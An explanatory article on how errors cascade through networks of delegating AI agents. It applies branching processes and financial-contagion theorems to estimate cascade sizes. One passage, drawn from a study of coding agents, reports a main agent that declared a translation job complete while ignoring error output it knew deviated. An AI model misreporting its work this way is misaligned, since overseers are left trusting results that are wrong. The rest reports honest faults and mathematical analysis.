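# Cascading failures among AI agents: branching-process estimates, and whether spreading delegation raises systemic risk

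## What does it mean for one AI agent to depend on another?

In a cascading failure, one part of a system breaks down, the parts that rely on it break down in turn, and the total damage can far exceed the first fault. Engineers study such failures in power grids, and economists study them in banking. AI agents are programs in which a large language model carries out tasks with little supervision. The same problem now arises among them because they increasingly call one another, hand over work and reuse one another's outputs.

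*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented manufacturing company that runs its supply chain with four agents. The forecasting agent predicts demand well until it misreads "10.5K units" as "105K units" in a bar chart in a quarterly sales report. The procurement agent works out the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at premium prices. The production-planning agent receives the forecast and confirmation that materials are on the way, so it rearranges the factory schedule, moves workers off other product lines and books overtime. The logistics agent then reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time human managers notice, the company has committed millions.

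Only the forecasting agent misread anything. The other three worked sensibly from a wrong number. The planning agent had two inputs that agreed with each other. Agreement normally counts as evidence, but here it didn't, because the order for materials existed only as a result of the misread chart.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts with the tools available and observes the outcome. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents because each has its own context, the text it is working from. Delegation means giving another agent a task. The agent that delegates is often called a "main agent" or "orchestrator", and the agent that takes the task is called a "sub-agent".

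Agent A depends on agent B if A uses B's output as input, whichever of them delegated the task, so dependence is broader than delegation. B is then A's supplier, and A is B's dependant. An agent has j suppliers and k dependants. In the factory, the planning agent has j = 2 (forecasting and procurement), and the forecasting agent has k = 2 (procurement and planning).

An agent fails when it delivers a wrong output or none at all, whether the fault began with that agent or came in with its inputs. The seed is the first failure, which no other agent's failure caused. The cascade is the seed and every failure that follows from it, and the cascade size is the number of agents that have failed when the spreading stops. The size can also be given as a share of all agents. The misread chart produces a cascade of size four, or 100%. Cascade size doesn't measure the money lost. If the forecast had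 been wrong by a tenth instead of a factor of ten, the bill would have been much smaller, but the cascade size could still have been four.

### The brief and the result

A delegation creates two dependency links between agents. The sub-agent depends on the brief it receives from the main agent, and the main agent depends on the result the sub-agent returns. A fault can therefore travel in either direction.

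Reid and colleagues' 2026 report illustrates the downward direction with another invented example. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without specifying a departure airport or fare class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, which fit an executive at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The request it received was accurate but incomplete, and it did not ask for the missing details.

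Real cases are similar but less tidy. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot's Kimi Code), once with sub-agents and once without. They then read all 1,062 runs in which delegation was available. In one, Kimi Code was rebuilding a Python file-handling library. The main agent had never told its sub-agents how their pieces should fit together, so one wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first joint test run reported nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the two versions.

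Faults also pass from sub-agents back up to the main agent. In a different Kimi Code run, four sub-agents each translated one module of a program. The main agent combined the modules and checked the normal output. It ignored the error output, although it already knew of a deviation there, and declared the job complete.

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) estimates how often delegation fails in each direction. For briefs, it uses 1,012 benchmark runs of multi-agent systems that other researchers had already labelled for coordination failures, and estimates that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target. For results, it examines web searches that returned exactly one item, and finds that the agent's next turn mentioned that item 57.1% of the time. Multiplying this rate by the share of briefs that stay on target gives a 53.6% chance that a finding survives one extra layer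 of delegation.

That last figure is somewhat doubtful because it measures the loss of search results rather than sub-agents' reports, which are written for the main agent to use. It also counts items that the agent rightly ignored as lost. The estimate for briefs rests largely on one software framework, and He treats it as an upper bound on the loss. Both figures cover work that is lost or misdirected, but not wrong numbers that arrive intact and do harm. Still, they support treating the brief and the result as separate points of failure.

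An agent can depend on another without either delegating to the other. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report counts as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both can write to. Li and colleagues found that such shared spaces caused more trouble than briefs did. Of the 804 coordination faults they identified, 267 involved agents overwriting or contaminating shared files and environments, while 28 involved briefs that left out requirements or sub-agents that lacked an agreed interface. In one Claude Code run, two sub-agents that had given each other no tasks used the same temporary folder for their test files. One deleted and replaced the contents, and the other carried on with the wrong files.

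### How large agent teams are in 2026

The biggest teams are experiments. In November 2026 Anthropic described a run in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, calls it a "toy experiment". The helpers took work from the lead and shared notes and finished proofs through a common database and code repository, so an error could have spread along many links. But the task was unusually safe because a grader checked every submitted proof, which few other kinds of work allow.

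Everyday use involves far less delegation. Only 7.8% of the 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions he examined ever started a sub-agent. Those that did usually started one at a time, and no sub-agent started another. Reid and colleagues found a similar pattern in mid-2026 when they talked to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Many organisations had several agents, but hardly any had deliberately connected them, except mainly in coding tools. A cascade in such a system has very few connections through which to spread.

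This could change quickly, because the tools can already build much larger teams when a task seems to need them. With delegation switched on, Li and colleagues saw the average number of sub-agents rise from 6.7 on easy tasks to 15.8 on hard ones. On the hard tasks in the longest benchmark, Claude Code created an average of 134 sub-agents per task, with a peak of about 25 at once.

The number of agents in a system is a poor guide to how much they depend on one another, though. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that searched open-source software for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, but an agent that missed a bug did not undermine anyone else's search. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, where the parts have to work together. The older models' contributions often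 conflicted and never made it into the shared code. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most of these conflicts, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared code extensively and got most of its work accepted.

### Splitting and replication

Splitting and replication both spread a task over more agents. Splitting gives each agent a different part of the task, while replication gives several agents the same task and compares their results. Both raise j, the number of suppliers behind the final output, but they have opposite effects on the chance that this output is wrong.

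Suppose each agent errs 2% of the time, independently of the others. If a job needs ten parts and every one has to be right, it succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, and so fails 18.3% of the time. With fifty parts it fails 63.6% of the time. Now give the whole job to three agents and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which at worst happens with probability

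3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. With five copies the figure drops below 0.01%. So adding agents makes the output less reliable under splitting and more reliable under replication, even though a diagram of the links might look identical.

Both results depend on their assumptions. The splitting figure assumes that a tenth of the job is as error-prone as the whole. If a part one-tenth the size carried one-tenth the risk, 0.2%, at least one of ten parts would fail about 2% of the time, the same rate as for one agent doing the whole job, so splitting would add no risk. Splitting is riskier when the chance of an error does not shrink with the size of the part, as is probably true of errors caused by a badly written brief.

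The effect of a failure also depends on whether the job needs every part. Kimi Code once divided 22 commands of a program for processing biological sequences among 20 sub-agents and ran out of time with several commands missing. The program still passed 92 of 440 tests. In another run, the main agent gave five sub-agents everything except the core module, which it assigned to nobody, and the package passed no tests.

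Replication needs independent errors and a reliable way to compare the answers. Copies of one model may well make the same mistake, which a vote would not catch. If a fourth agent compares the answers and also errs 2% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 2.1%, slightly worse than using a single agent without a vote.

Counting votes is often impossible because two agents rarely write the same program. Li and colleagues observed something closer to selection. In one task, sub-agents supplied implementations based on two different versions of a text-conversion library, and the main agent compared them and kept the newer version's tables. The finished program passed more tests than the one the same coding agent wrote without sub-agents.

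Sub-agents usually work on different pieces of a task instead of duplicating each other's work, so adding more of them does not correct errors the way redundancy can in electronic circuits. When a circuit has unreliable parts, designers can feed a component several copies of the same signal so that the extra copies correct errors.

### Loans, capital and the question

Dependence between banks is easier to measure than dependence between agents. When one bank lends to another, its exposure is the amount it stands to lose, and its buffer is its capital, the excess of its assets over its debts. If the borrower defaults and the loss is larger than the lender's capital, the lender fails too and may pass losses on to its own creditors. For example, a bank with assets of 100 million and capital of 4 million cannot survive the complete loss of a 20 million loan. In terms of agents, the borrower is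 the supplier and the lender is the dependant.

A bank's tolerance is the share of its total assets that it can lose without failing, which is 4% for this bank. An agent's tolerance is the share of its input that it can lose without failing. Because an agent has no capital, its tolerance depends on how it uses its inputs. It is zero if the agent needs all ten parts of a split task, and one third if the agent takes the majority of three copies. The procurement agent in the factory had a single forecast and couldn't check it, so its tolerance was zero.

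Spreading reliance over more agents could make a system-wide failure more or less likely. Investors are usually advised to diversify so that no single loss is large, but among banks, spreading exposure can make the whole system more fragile. The calculations for splitting and replication cover only one output and the agents it directly depends on. The size of a cascade also depends on how many other agents use that output, and how many use theirs.

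## How does a branching process estimate the size of a cascade?

A branching process counts a cascade in generations. The seed is generation zero. The agents that fail directly because of it form generation one, the agents that fail because of those form generation two, and the count goes on until a generation is empty. The model leaves out what the agents do and how they connect. Its only input is a list of probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, where pᵢ is the chance that one failure directly causes exactly i others. The average of this distribution is the branching number:

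R = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …

Every failure has the same probabilities of causing zero, one, two or more further failures, independently of all the other failures. This is called a Galton-Watson process. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, trace the name to the 1870s, when Francis Galton wanted to know why prominent English families died out and asked Henry William Watson to work out the odds. David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam derived a formula for the total size in 1944, while studying how neutrons multiply in a nuclear chain reaction.

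The use of branching processes closest to modeling cascades among AI agents comes from power engineering, where the loss of one line can overload others. Engineers have fitted branching processes to both simulated blackouts and real outage records. They like the method because it needs little data. In *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) needed about 18,000 simulated cascades to measure the distribution of line outages directly, but only 1,400 to estimate it with a branching process.

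### The average size

If one failure causes R others on average, generation one contains R failures on average, generation two R², generation three R³. When R is below 1, the average cascade size is therefore

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

Suppose an agent has four dependants on average, and a fault in its output makes each of them fail with transmission probability q = 0.2. Then R = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the average cascade has five failures, including the seed. At R = 0.9 the average is 10, and at R = 0.95 it is 20. When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the predicted size. When R is 1 or more, the average is infinite.

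### Whether the cascade stops

Let y be the chance that a cascade starting from one failure eventually stops. If the seed causes i failures, the cascade stops only if the cascades from all i of them stop, which has probability yⁱ. Averaging over i gives

y = p₀ + p₁y + p₂y² + … = G(y).

The function G is the generating function of the offspring distribution, "offspring" being the failures that one failure directly causes.

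This equation always has the solution y = 1, because the probabilities add up to one. Watson found that solution and wrongly concluded that every family must die out. When R is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct chance of stopping. We can see why by calculating the chance of stopping one generation at a time. Generation one is empty with probability p₀, which equals G(0), generation two with probability G(G(0)), generation three with probability G(G(G(0))), and so on. These probabilities rise from zero and converge to the smallest solution.

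R determines whether the curve G meets the diagonal before y = 1. G curves upwards between y = 0 and y = 1, where it reaches 1 with slope R. If R is greater than 1, the curve must also meet the diagonal at some smaller y. If R is 1 or less, there is no earlier meeting point and the cascade is certain to stop, unless each failure always causes exactly one other.

For an agent with two dependants, each of which fails with probability q, the equation is y = (1 − q + qy)². Its solutions are 1 and ((1 − q)/q)². With q = 0.6, R is 1.2 and the smaller solution is 0.44, so the cascade has a 56% chance of never stopping. Real systems are finite, so in practice "never stopping" means growing until few agents are left to fail.

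The chance that a cascade never dies out depends on both R and the variance, σ², of the number of failures that each failure directly causes. Corral and Font-Clos show that for R slightly above 1, this chance is roughly 2(R − 1)/σ². For the same R, more cascades die out early if a few failures cause many others and most cause none.

### Why the mean misleads

To get the whole distribution of sizes, one has to choose an offspring distribution. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution, pᵢ = e^(−R) Rⁱ/i!, which needs no number except R. It is a good approximation when each failure could affect many others, each with a small and independent chance. Qi and colleagues assume it for power outages on those grounds. The cascade size n then follows the Borel distribution:

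P(n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

Its mean is 1/(1 − R), as before, and its standard deviation is the square root of R/(1 − R)³.

At R = 0.8, the mean cascade size is 5 failures and the standard deviation is 10. The mean is a poor guide to the size of a single cascade because most are smaller and a few are much larger. About 45% of seeds cause no further failures (P(1) = e^(−0.8) = 0.449), about 61% of cascades have at most two failures, and three quarters have fewer than five. About one in twenty has more than 20, and these few contain 38% of all failures.

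This makes R hard to judge from everyday experience. A company that watches its agents for a month will mostly see faults that go nowhere, and it would see nearly the same thing if R were much closer to 1:

| R | Seeds that cause nothing further | Mean cascade size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 39% | 20 | 87 |

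Between R = 0.8 and R = 0.95 the share of harmless seeds falls by only six percentage points, while the mean size quadruples.

### At the threshold

For large cascades the Borel formula has a simpler approximation, which Gualdi, Medo and Zhang (2010), in *Self-organized model of cascade spreading*, use to model simultaneous falls in share prices. The chance of size n is roughly proportional to

n^(−3/2) × e^(−n/n*), where n* = 1/(R − 1 − ln R).

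The second factor makes cascades much larger than n* very rare. At R = 0.8, n* is about 43, and only about one cascade in 700 has more than 100 failures. As R approaches 1, n* grows without limit, and at R = 1 the second factor disappears, leaving a power law with exponent 3/2. About 8% of cascades then have more than 100 failures and 0.8% have more than 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in size makes a cascade only ten times rarer. The average cascade size at R = 1 is infinite, even though every cascade eventually stops.

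Corral and Font-Clos note that the exponent is the same for any offspring distribution with a finite variance, not just the Poisson. But observed cascades often have other exponents. The energy of earthquakes follows a power law with an exponent near 1.67, and Gualdi and colleagues measured 2.19 for the number of large American companies whose shares fell by more than 10% on the same day. A power law in the data is therefore weak evidence that a system behaves like a branching process at R = 1.

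In some systems, R is exactly 1 by construction. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, study a model in which each node can hold as many units of load as it has links. When a node reaches that limit, it passes one unit along every link. A unit arriving at a node with d links makes it reach the limit with probability 1/d, and the node then passes on d units. Each arriving unit thus causes one further arrival on average, whatever the value of d. AI agents have no obvious counterpart to this balance, so for them R = 1 matters mainly as the border between cascades that die out and cascades that can keep growing.

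### Above the threshold

When R exceeds 1, some cascades die out early, and the rest grow until they reach a substantial share of all agents. The size of these larger cascades follows from a short argument about a single agent.

Let S be the share of agents that a large cascade eventually brings down. Pick an agent at random. If its suppliers were all to fail, the number of them whose faults would bring it down is Poisson with mean R. Only a share S of suppliers actually fail, so the number of fatal faults that reach the agent is Poisson with mean RS. The agent survives if that number is zero, which has probability e^(−RS). The share that fails is therefore

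S = 1 − e^(−RS).

When R is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. At R = 1.2, S ≈ 0.31; at R = 1.5, S ≈ 0.58; and at R = 2, S ≈ 0.80. The share rises steeply just past the threshold, so moving R from 1 to 1.2 exposes almost a third of the system.

In a network of 10,000 agents with R = 1.2, a large cascade brings down about 3,100 agents, while cascades that die out average fewer than six failures. The average over all seeds is nearly 1,000, but cascades of about that size almost never occur.

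### The chance of a large cascade

S is the fraction of agents that a large cascade brings down, and C = 1 − y is the chance that a seed starts one. With Poisson offspring, the generating function is G(y) = e^(−R(1 − y)), so C satisfies C = 1 − e^(−RC), which is also the equation for S. At R = 1.2, 31% of seeds start a large cascade, and each large cascade brings down 31% of the agents.

That match holds in the Poisson case but not in general. The chance of a large cascade depends on how many dependants each failure brings down, because the cascade has to spread from the seed, while its size depends on how many suppliers could bring down each agent. If links form at random and all faults are equally contagious, both numbers are Poisson with mean R, so the two calculations are identical.

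If every agent instead has exactly two dependants, chosen at random, and q = 0.6, R is still 1.2. The chance of a large cascade is 56%, as in the two-dependant example, because no agent has zero dependants and so fewer cascades die at the start. The number of suppliers per agent is still random and approximately Poisson, so the size stays at 31%.

Differences between agents can make the chance of a large cascade lower or higher than its size, the share of agents it reaches. Miller's *Predicting the size and probability of epidemics in a population* studies diseases, but the same mathematics applies to faults. If agents have four dependants on average and q = 0.375, then R = 1.5. When every agent's faults are equally contagious, the chance and the size are both 58%. If instead 37.5% of agents have faults that bring down every dependant, while the other agents' faults are harmless to others,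 R and the size are unchanged. The chance of a large cascade falls to 22%, however, because most initial faults now cannot spread. If the agents differ in vulnerability instead, with 37.5% failing whenever a supplier is faulty and the rest immune, the chance is 58% and the size is 22%.

Miller proves that these all-or-nothing cases are the extremes. For a given average q, uneven contagiousness lowers the chance of a large cascade and uneven vulnerability lowers its size. Simulations on a random network of 100,000 nodes agreed well with the predictions.

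### When a network behaves like a tree

A branching process has no loops, so each failure brings down only agents that no other part of the cascade has reached. Agents in a network can share dependants, so two branches of a cascade may reach the same agent. The process then counts that agent twice, or treats it as having one failed supplier instead of two.

In a large, sparse random network, such meetings are rare at first. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* notes that the chance of a link leading back to a node's immediate surroundings is inversely proportional to the number of nodes. If 20 failures land on agents at random, the chance that at least two land on the same agent is about 2% among 10,000 agents and 87% among 100. The approximation therefore suits large populations of agents much better than the teams of a few dozen that are common in experiments.

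The Poisson distribution also follows from the links in such a network. If each of the N − 1 other nodes links to a given node with a small probability c/N, the number of links is approximately Poisson with mean c. *Interacting stochastic processes on sparse random graphs* (2024) gives the exact result: as N grows and c stays fixed, the surroundings of a random node increasingly resemble a Galton-Watson tree with Poisson offspring. If each link passes on a fault with probability q, the number of direct failures is Poisson with mean R = cq. When the links have different weights, or agents tolerate some faulty input, q is no longer a single number and R is harder to calculate.

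A second advantage of locally tree-like networks is that an agent's suppliers have no short connection to each other except through that agent. *A framework for cascade size calculations on random networks* (Burkholz and Schweitzer, 2017) explains that the calculation can therefore treat the failures of a node's neighbours as independent of each other, although the node's own failure still depends on theirs. The equation for S also relies on this independence. By the time a cascade has reached a third of all agents, many agents have several failed suppliers, and the tree of early failures has long been inaccurate. The equation still works because it looks at one agent and its suppliers instead of following the cascade outwards.

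Real networks are not random, and they contain loops. Takemoto, Tamura and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks*, tested the method on maps of the chemical reactions in two bacteria, in yeast and in humans. They removed one reaction at a time, computed how many others would stop for lack of ingredients, and compared the results with a branching process's predictions. To estimate R, they let damage spread only through reactions with a single supplier, since a reaction with an alternative source can continue. Their estimates of R ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, and the predicted sizes agreed well with the computed ones despite the loops.

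The Poisson assumption did less well, because a few reactions had far more offspring than it predicts. A distribution with a heavier tail fitted better. A few widely used agents could produce a similarly heavy tail in cascades among agents.

Brummitt and colleagues also found good agreement when they simulated their load model on two connected power grids in the southeastern United States. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Tree-Based Theory for Networks with Clustering* (Melnik, Hackett and colleagues, 2010) reports accurate results on several networks full of short loops.

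### Several types of agent

A single R treats all failures alike, but some agents do more harm than others. Suppose a company runs many teams of planning agents and coding agents. A wrong plan makes two coding agents fail on average. Faulty code misleads 0.3 planning agents on average, all of them in other teams. These averages form the mean-offspring matrix:

| | Planning agents brought down | Coding agents brought down |
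|---|---|---|
| One failed planning agent | 0 | 2 |
| One failed coding agent | 0.3 | 0 |

If the company has equal numbers of planning and coding agents, the failure of a randomly chosen agent directly causes (2 + 0.3)/2 = 1.15 others on average. Cascades always die out in this system, even though that average is above the threshold of 1. One failed planning agent leads to two failed coding agents, which lead to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 failed planning agents. The expected number of new failures is therefore multiplied by 0.6 every two generations, or by √0.6 ≈ 0.77 per generation. The simple average overstates the spread because most of the agents that fail in a cascade are coding agents, which cause few further failures.

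The figure 0.77 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the long-run factor by which the expected number of failures changes from one generation to the next. With several types of agent, this eigenvalue replaces R. If it is 1 or less, every cascade stops. If faulty code misled an average of 0.6 planning agents instead of 0.3, the eigenvalue would rise to √1.2 ≈ 1.10 and large cascades would become possible. *From Spark to Fire*, a 2026 paper on errors among language-model agents, uses a similar eigenvalue test.

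The eigenvalue determines whether a cascade can grow without limit, but the expected number of failures also depends on which type of agent fails first. In the original example, a cascade averages 7.5 failures if it starts with a planning agent and 3.25 if it starts with a coding agent.

Qi and colleagues applied the same mathematics to several types of outage. In simulations of a standard test grid with 118 connection points, they estimated R at 0.45 when they counted only tripped power lines. The estimate rose to 0.55 when they added load shedding, in which the grid cuts off some customers' supply, and to 0.64 when they also added connection points that had lost their link to the grid. They concluded that counting only one type of outage underestimates how close the grid is to the threshold.

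There is some reason to doubt this, because the largest eigenvalue of their own matrix for line outages and load shedding is still about 0.45. It stays that low because shedding one unit of load trips only 0.0018 lines on average. The higher figures come from dividing all the outages that followed an earlier one by the total number of outages. Qi and colleagues prefer this ratio because it does not assume Poisson offspring. But it also counts load shedding that leads to nothing else, so the matrix seems the better guide to whether a cascade can keep growing. Similarly, the failure of a sub-agent whose output no other agent uses would make a cascade larger without helping it continue.

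## How is the estimate made when links have directions and weights?

If every link passes on a fault with the same probability q, R is q times the average number of dependants. But loans between banks have a direction and vary greatly in size, and a loss that ruins one lender may barely affect another. In *Resilience to contagion in financial networks*, Amini, Cont and Minca (2011) worked out how far defaults spread under these conditions. Their formula for R applies to any network in which a node fails once its losses exceed a limit.

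### Exposures, capital and the order of defaults

The calculation starts from the exposure matrix, a table of who has lent how much to whom. Its entry e(a, b) is the amount that bank a loses if bank b defaults. Here is an invented example with four banks, in millions:

| Lender | Lent to A | Lent to B | Lent to C | Lent to D | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 6 | – | 0 | 4 | 5 |
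| C | 3 | 5 | – | 2 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | – | 5 |

Each row shows a bank's suppliers, and each column shows its dependants. C has lent to three banks and borrowed from one, so j = 3 and k = 1. A bank's capital ratio γ is its capital divided by its total lending to other banks, which is 4/10 = 0.4 for C. This tolerance is relative to interbank loans alone, not all the bank's assets.

Suppose A defaults. Its lenders get nothing back in the short run, because claims on a failed bank stay frozen until liquidation, which can take months. B loses 6 million, more than its capital, and fails. C loses 3 million and survives at first, but B's failure costs it another 5 million and it fails too. D then loses 3 million and survives, so the cascade size is three.

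The number of defaults needed to bring C down depends on their order. If B defaults first, the loss of 5 million is enough. In any other order, it takes two defaults. For a given order, a bank's default threshold θ is the number of defaults among its borrowers that brings it down. B comes first in a third of all possible orders, so C counts as one third of a bank with θ = 1 and two thirds of a bank with θ = 2. Averaging in this way over all banks with j suppliers and k dependants gives p(j,k,θ), the share of them with threshold θ. Banks that are insolvent from the start have θ = 0.

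The loan from C to B is a contagious link because it exceeds C's capital. A bank has threshold 1 exactly when its loan to the first borrower to default exceeds its capital. So p(j,k,1) is also the share of contagious links among all the loans these banks have made.

### Shuffling the borrowers

Regulators seldom have the full matrix. Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, points out that data on cross-border loans are hard to collect and that the network may change daily, while the distribution of the numbers of links stays fairly constant. Amini and colleagues therefore keep each bank's capital, its j and k, and the sizes of its loans, but draw the borrowers at random. Their method, called the configuration model, splits every loan into a lender's half, which keeps the amount, and a borrower's half, then pairs the halves at random. A large, sparse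 network built this way is locally tree-like.

### The share of banks that fail

Let μ(j,k) be the share of banks with j suppliers and k dependants. Let λ be the average number of suppliers, which is also the average number of dependants because every link has one of each. Finally, let π be the chance that a randomly chosen link has a failed supplier. After one more round of the cascade, this chance becomes

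I(π) = Σ (k/λ) μ(j,k) p(j,k,θ) P(Bin(j,π) ≥ θ),

summed over all j, k and θ. Bin(j,π) is the number of failed suppliers a bank has if each of its j suppliers has failed independently with probability π. The last factor is therefore the chance that enough of them have failed to bring the bank down. The factor k/λ is there because the supplier on a random link is not a typical bank. A bank with ten dependants is the supplier on ten links, so a random link is ten times as likely to lead to it as to a bank with one dependant.

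At the start, π is the share of links whose suppliers are already insolvent, which equals I(0). Applying I again and again raises π until it reaches π*, the smallest solution of I(π) = π. The main theorem is that, as the network grows, the share of banks that fail converges to

Σ μ(j,k) p(j,k,θ) P(Bin(j,π*) ≥ θ).

This sum omits the factor k/λ because it counts banks instead of links. If π* = 1, almost every bank fails. If π* is below 1, the theorem also requires the slope of I at π* to be less than 1, so that the curve crosses the diagonal there. If the curve only touched the diagonal, small random variations could carry the cascade past that point.

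When the numbers of links are Poisson and each link is either fatal or harmless, I(π) = π reduces to the simpler equation S = 1 − e^(−RS).

### The branching number

While few banks have failed, hardly any bank has two failed borrowers, so only banks with threshold 1 matter. For small π, the map is then approximately I(0) + Rπ, where

R = Σ (jk/λ) μ(j,k) p(j,k,1).

The lecture notes *Stochastic Processes and Financial Mathematics (part two)* (2024) derive essentially the same formula by following a single defaulted loan from a failed borrower to its lender. The chance that this lender has j suppliers and k dependants is jμ(j,k)/λ. The factor j appears because a lender with six suppliers has six links through which a fault can arrive, so a random fault is six times as likely to reach it as a lender with one supplier. The lender then fails with probability p(j,k,1), and its failure affects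 k further links. Multiplying these three factors and summing over all j and k gives R. Gai and Kapadia suggested essentially this analysis in 2010, according to *Modelling discussion on financial networks* (2024). For AI agents, p(j,k,1) becomes the response function f(j), the chance that an agent with j suppliers fails when exactly one of them does.

The product jk makes R depend on whether the nodes with many suppliers also have many dependants. Suppose a quarter of all links are contagious, and half the nodes have one supplier while the other half have five, for an average of three. If every node has three dependants, R is 0.75. If the nodes with five suppliers also have five dependants and the others have one, R rises to 1.08 and large cascades become possible. If the nodes with five suppliers have one dependant and the others have five, R drops to 0.42. The number of links is the same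 in all three cases.

R is therefore hard to predict from the average number of links. Amini and colleagues show this with three networks in which each bank's loans are equal in size and a single default ruins only banks with one or two borrowers. R is 0.67 in the network that averages two links per bank and 0.75 in the one that averages three. It is 0 in the one that averages four, because every bank there has four borrowers and so no link is contagious.

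### A worked example

If every node has three suppliers and three dependants, jk/λ = 3 and R is three times the share of contagious links. With 25% of links contagious, R = 0.75.

When R is below 1 and a small share ε of nodes fails at the start, the final share of failures is approximately

ε × (1 + F/(1 − R)), where F = Σ j μ(j,k) p(j,k,1).

F is the average number of contagious links per node, which is also the average number of failures that a random seed causes directly. Each later generation is R times as large as the one before, so the failures after the seed add up to F/(1 − R). In the example F is also 0.75, so the multiplier, which includes the seed, is 1 + 0.75/0.25 = 4. If 0.1% of nodes fail at the start, about 0.4% fail in total.

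If 40% of links are contagious, R = 1.2 and a single seed can start a large cascade. Let y be the chance that the spread along one particular link dies out. With probability 1 − p the dependant survives, and with probability p it fails, in which case the spread along all three of its own outgoing links has to die out. So

y = 1 − p + p y³.

(The 2011 text omits the 1 − p term, which covers the case where the dependant survives.) For p = 0.4, the smaller solution is y ≈ 0.823. The seed has three dependants, so the cascade dies out with probability 0.823³ ≈ 0.56 and becomes large with probability 0.44. With five independent seeds, the chance of a large cascade is about 95%. The main theorem assumes that a fixed share of a very large network fails at the start, which means there are so many seeds that a large cascade is practically certain.

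R does not determine how large this cascade gets, because that also depends on nodes with higher thresholds. Suppose 40% of nodes have threshold 1. If the other 60% fail only when all three of their suppliers have failed, the equation is

π = 0.4 × (1 − (1 − π)³) + 0.6π³,

and a large cascade stops at 20% of the network. If two failed suppliers are enough to bring those nodes down, the only positive solution is π = 1 and practically every node fails. R is 1.2 in both cases.

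Higher thresholds also matter when R is below 1. In the earlier example with R = 0.75, a quarter of nodes have threshold 1 and the rest have threshold 2. If 1% of nodes fail at the start, the total is 5.6%, not the 4% that the multiplier predicts. If slightly more than 1.2% fail at the start, every node eventually fails. An R below 1 therefore protects a network only against sufficiently small shocks.

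### Measuring R in a real network

The formula is much simpler for a particular network. Amini, Cont and Minca (2016), in *Systemic Risk in Stochastic Financial Networks*, multiply each bank's number of dependants by its number of contagious links, add up the products and divide by the total number of links. In the four-bank example, A, B, C and D have two, one, one and three dependants, which makes seven links in all. A, B and C have one contagious link each and D has none, so R = (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/7 = 0.57. This figure means little with only four banks, and A's default still brought down two others. To calculate R, a regulator needs only each bank's number of dependants and number of contagious links, which the bank can report without revealing its partners.

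It also shows that R rises when banks have less capital. If a market fall first cost every bank in the table 2.5 million, all four would still be solvent, but all seven links would be contagious, and R would rise to 10/7 = 1.43 without any bank making a new loan.

The 2016 slides also contain a bound that doesn't depend on random wiring. It uses β, the highest expected number of lenders that any one bank's default alone would ruin. If β is below 1, the average number of failures that spread through contagious links, seeds included, is at most 1/(1 − β) per seed. The bound is conservative because a single dangerous bank can push β above 1 even if R is far lower. It also leaves out banks that fail from several smaller losses combined.

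### What the theorem proves

The results for large networks hold in the limit as the number of banks grows. If R is below 1, a small enough initial share of failures keeps the final share as small as desired. If R is above 1, then with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows, a substantial share of all banks form a group connected by contagious links, in which any one bank's failure can bring down all the others.

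The proof builds the random network link by link as the cascade spreads. Each step takes one unexamined link of a failed borrower and pairs it with a random lender's half-link. That lender absorbs the loss or fails, so each step causes at most one default. This procedure generates networks with the same probabilities as drawing all the links in advance, an argument called a coupling. Because the borrowers default in random order, the proof can also assign every bank its threshold at the start, after which it no longer needs the loan sizes.

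The cascade can then be tracked by counting the solvent banks with each combination of j, k, θ and number of failed borrowers so far. In a large network, these counts closely follow a set of differential equations with an exact solution. Once a share π of all links has been examined, a bank's number of failed borrowers follows the binomial distribution Bin(j,π). The number of failed banks' links still to examine, divided by the number of banks in the network, is λ(I(π) − π). The cascade stops when this reaches zero, at π*.

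This proof doesn't use the branching process, which Amini and colleagues present in a remark as a heuristic reason why the threshold lies at R = 1. In the worked example, the 44% comes from that heuristic, and the shares of 20% and 100% follow from the theorem.

*Limit Theorems for Default Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Amini, Cao and Sulem, 2021) later gave a simpler proof and showed that the final number of failures is normally distributed around the predicted value. The typical error in the predicted share of failures is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of banks, so the prediction is about ten times more precise for a network a hundred times larger. Like the branching estimate, these results require a large network with few short loops.

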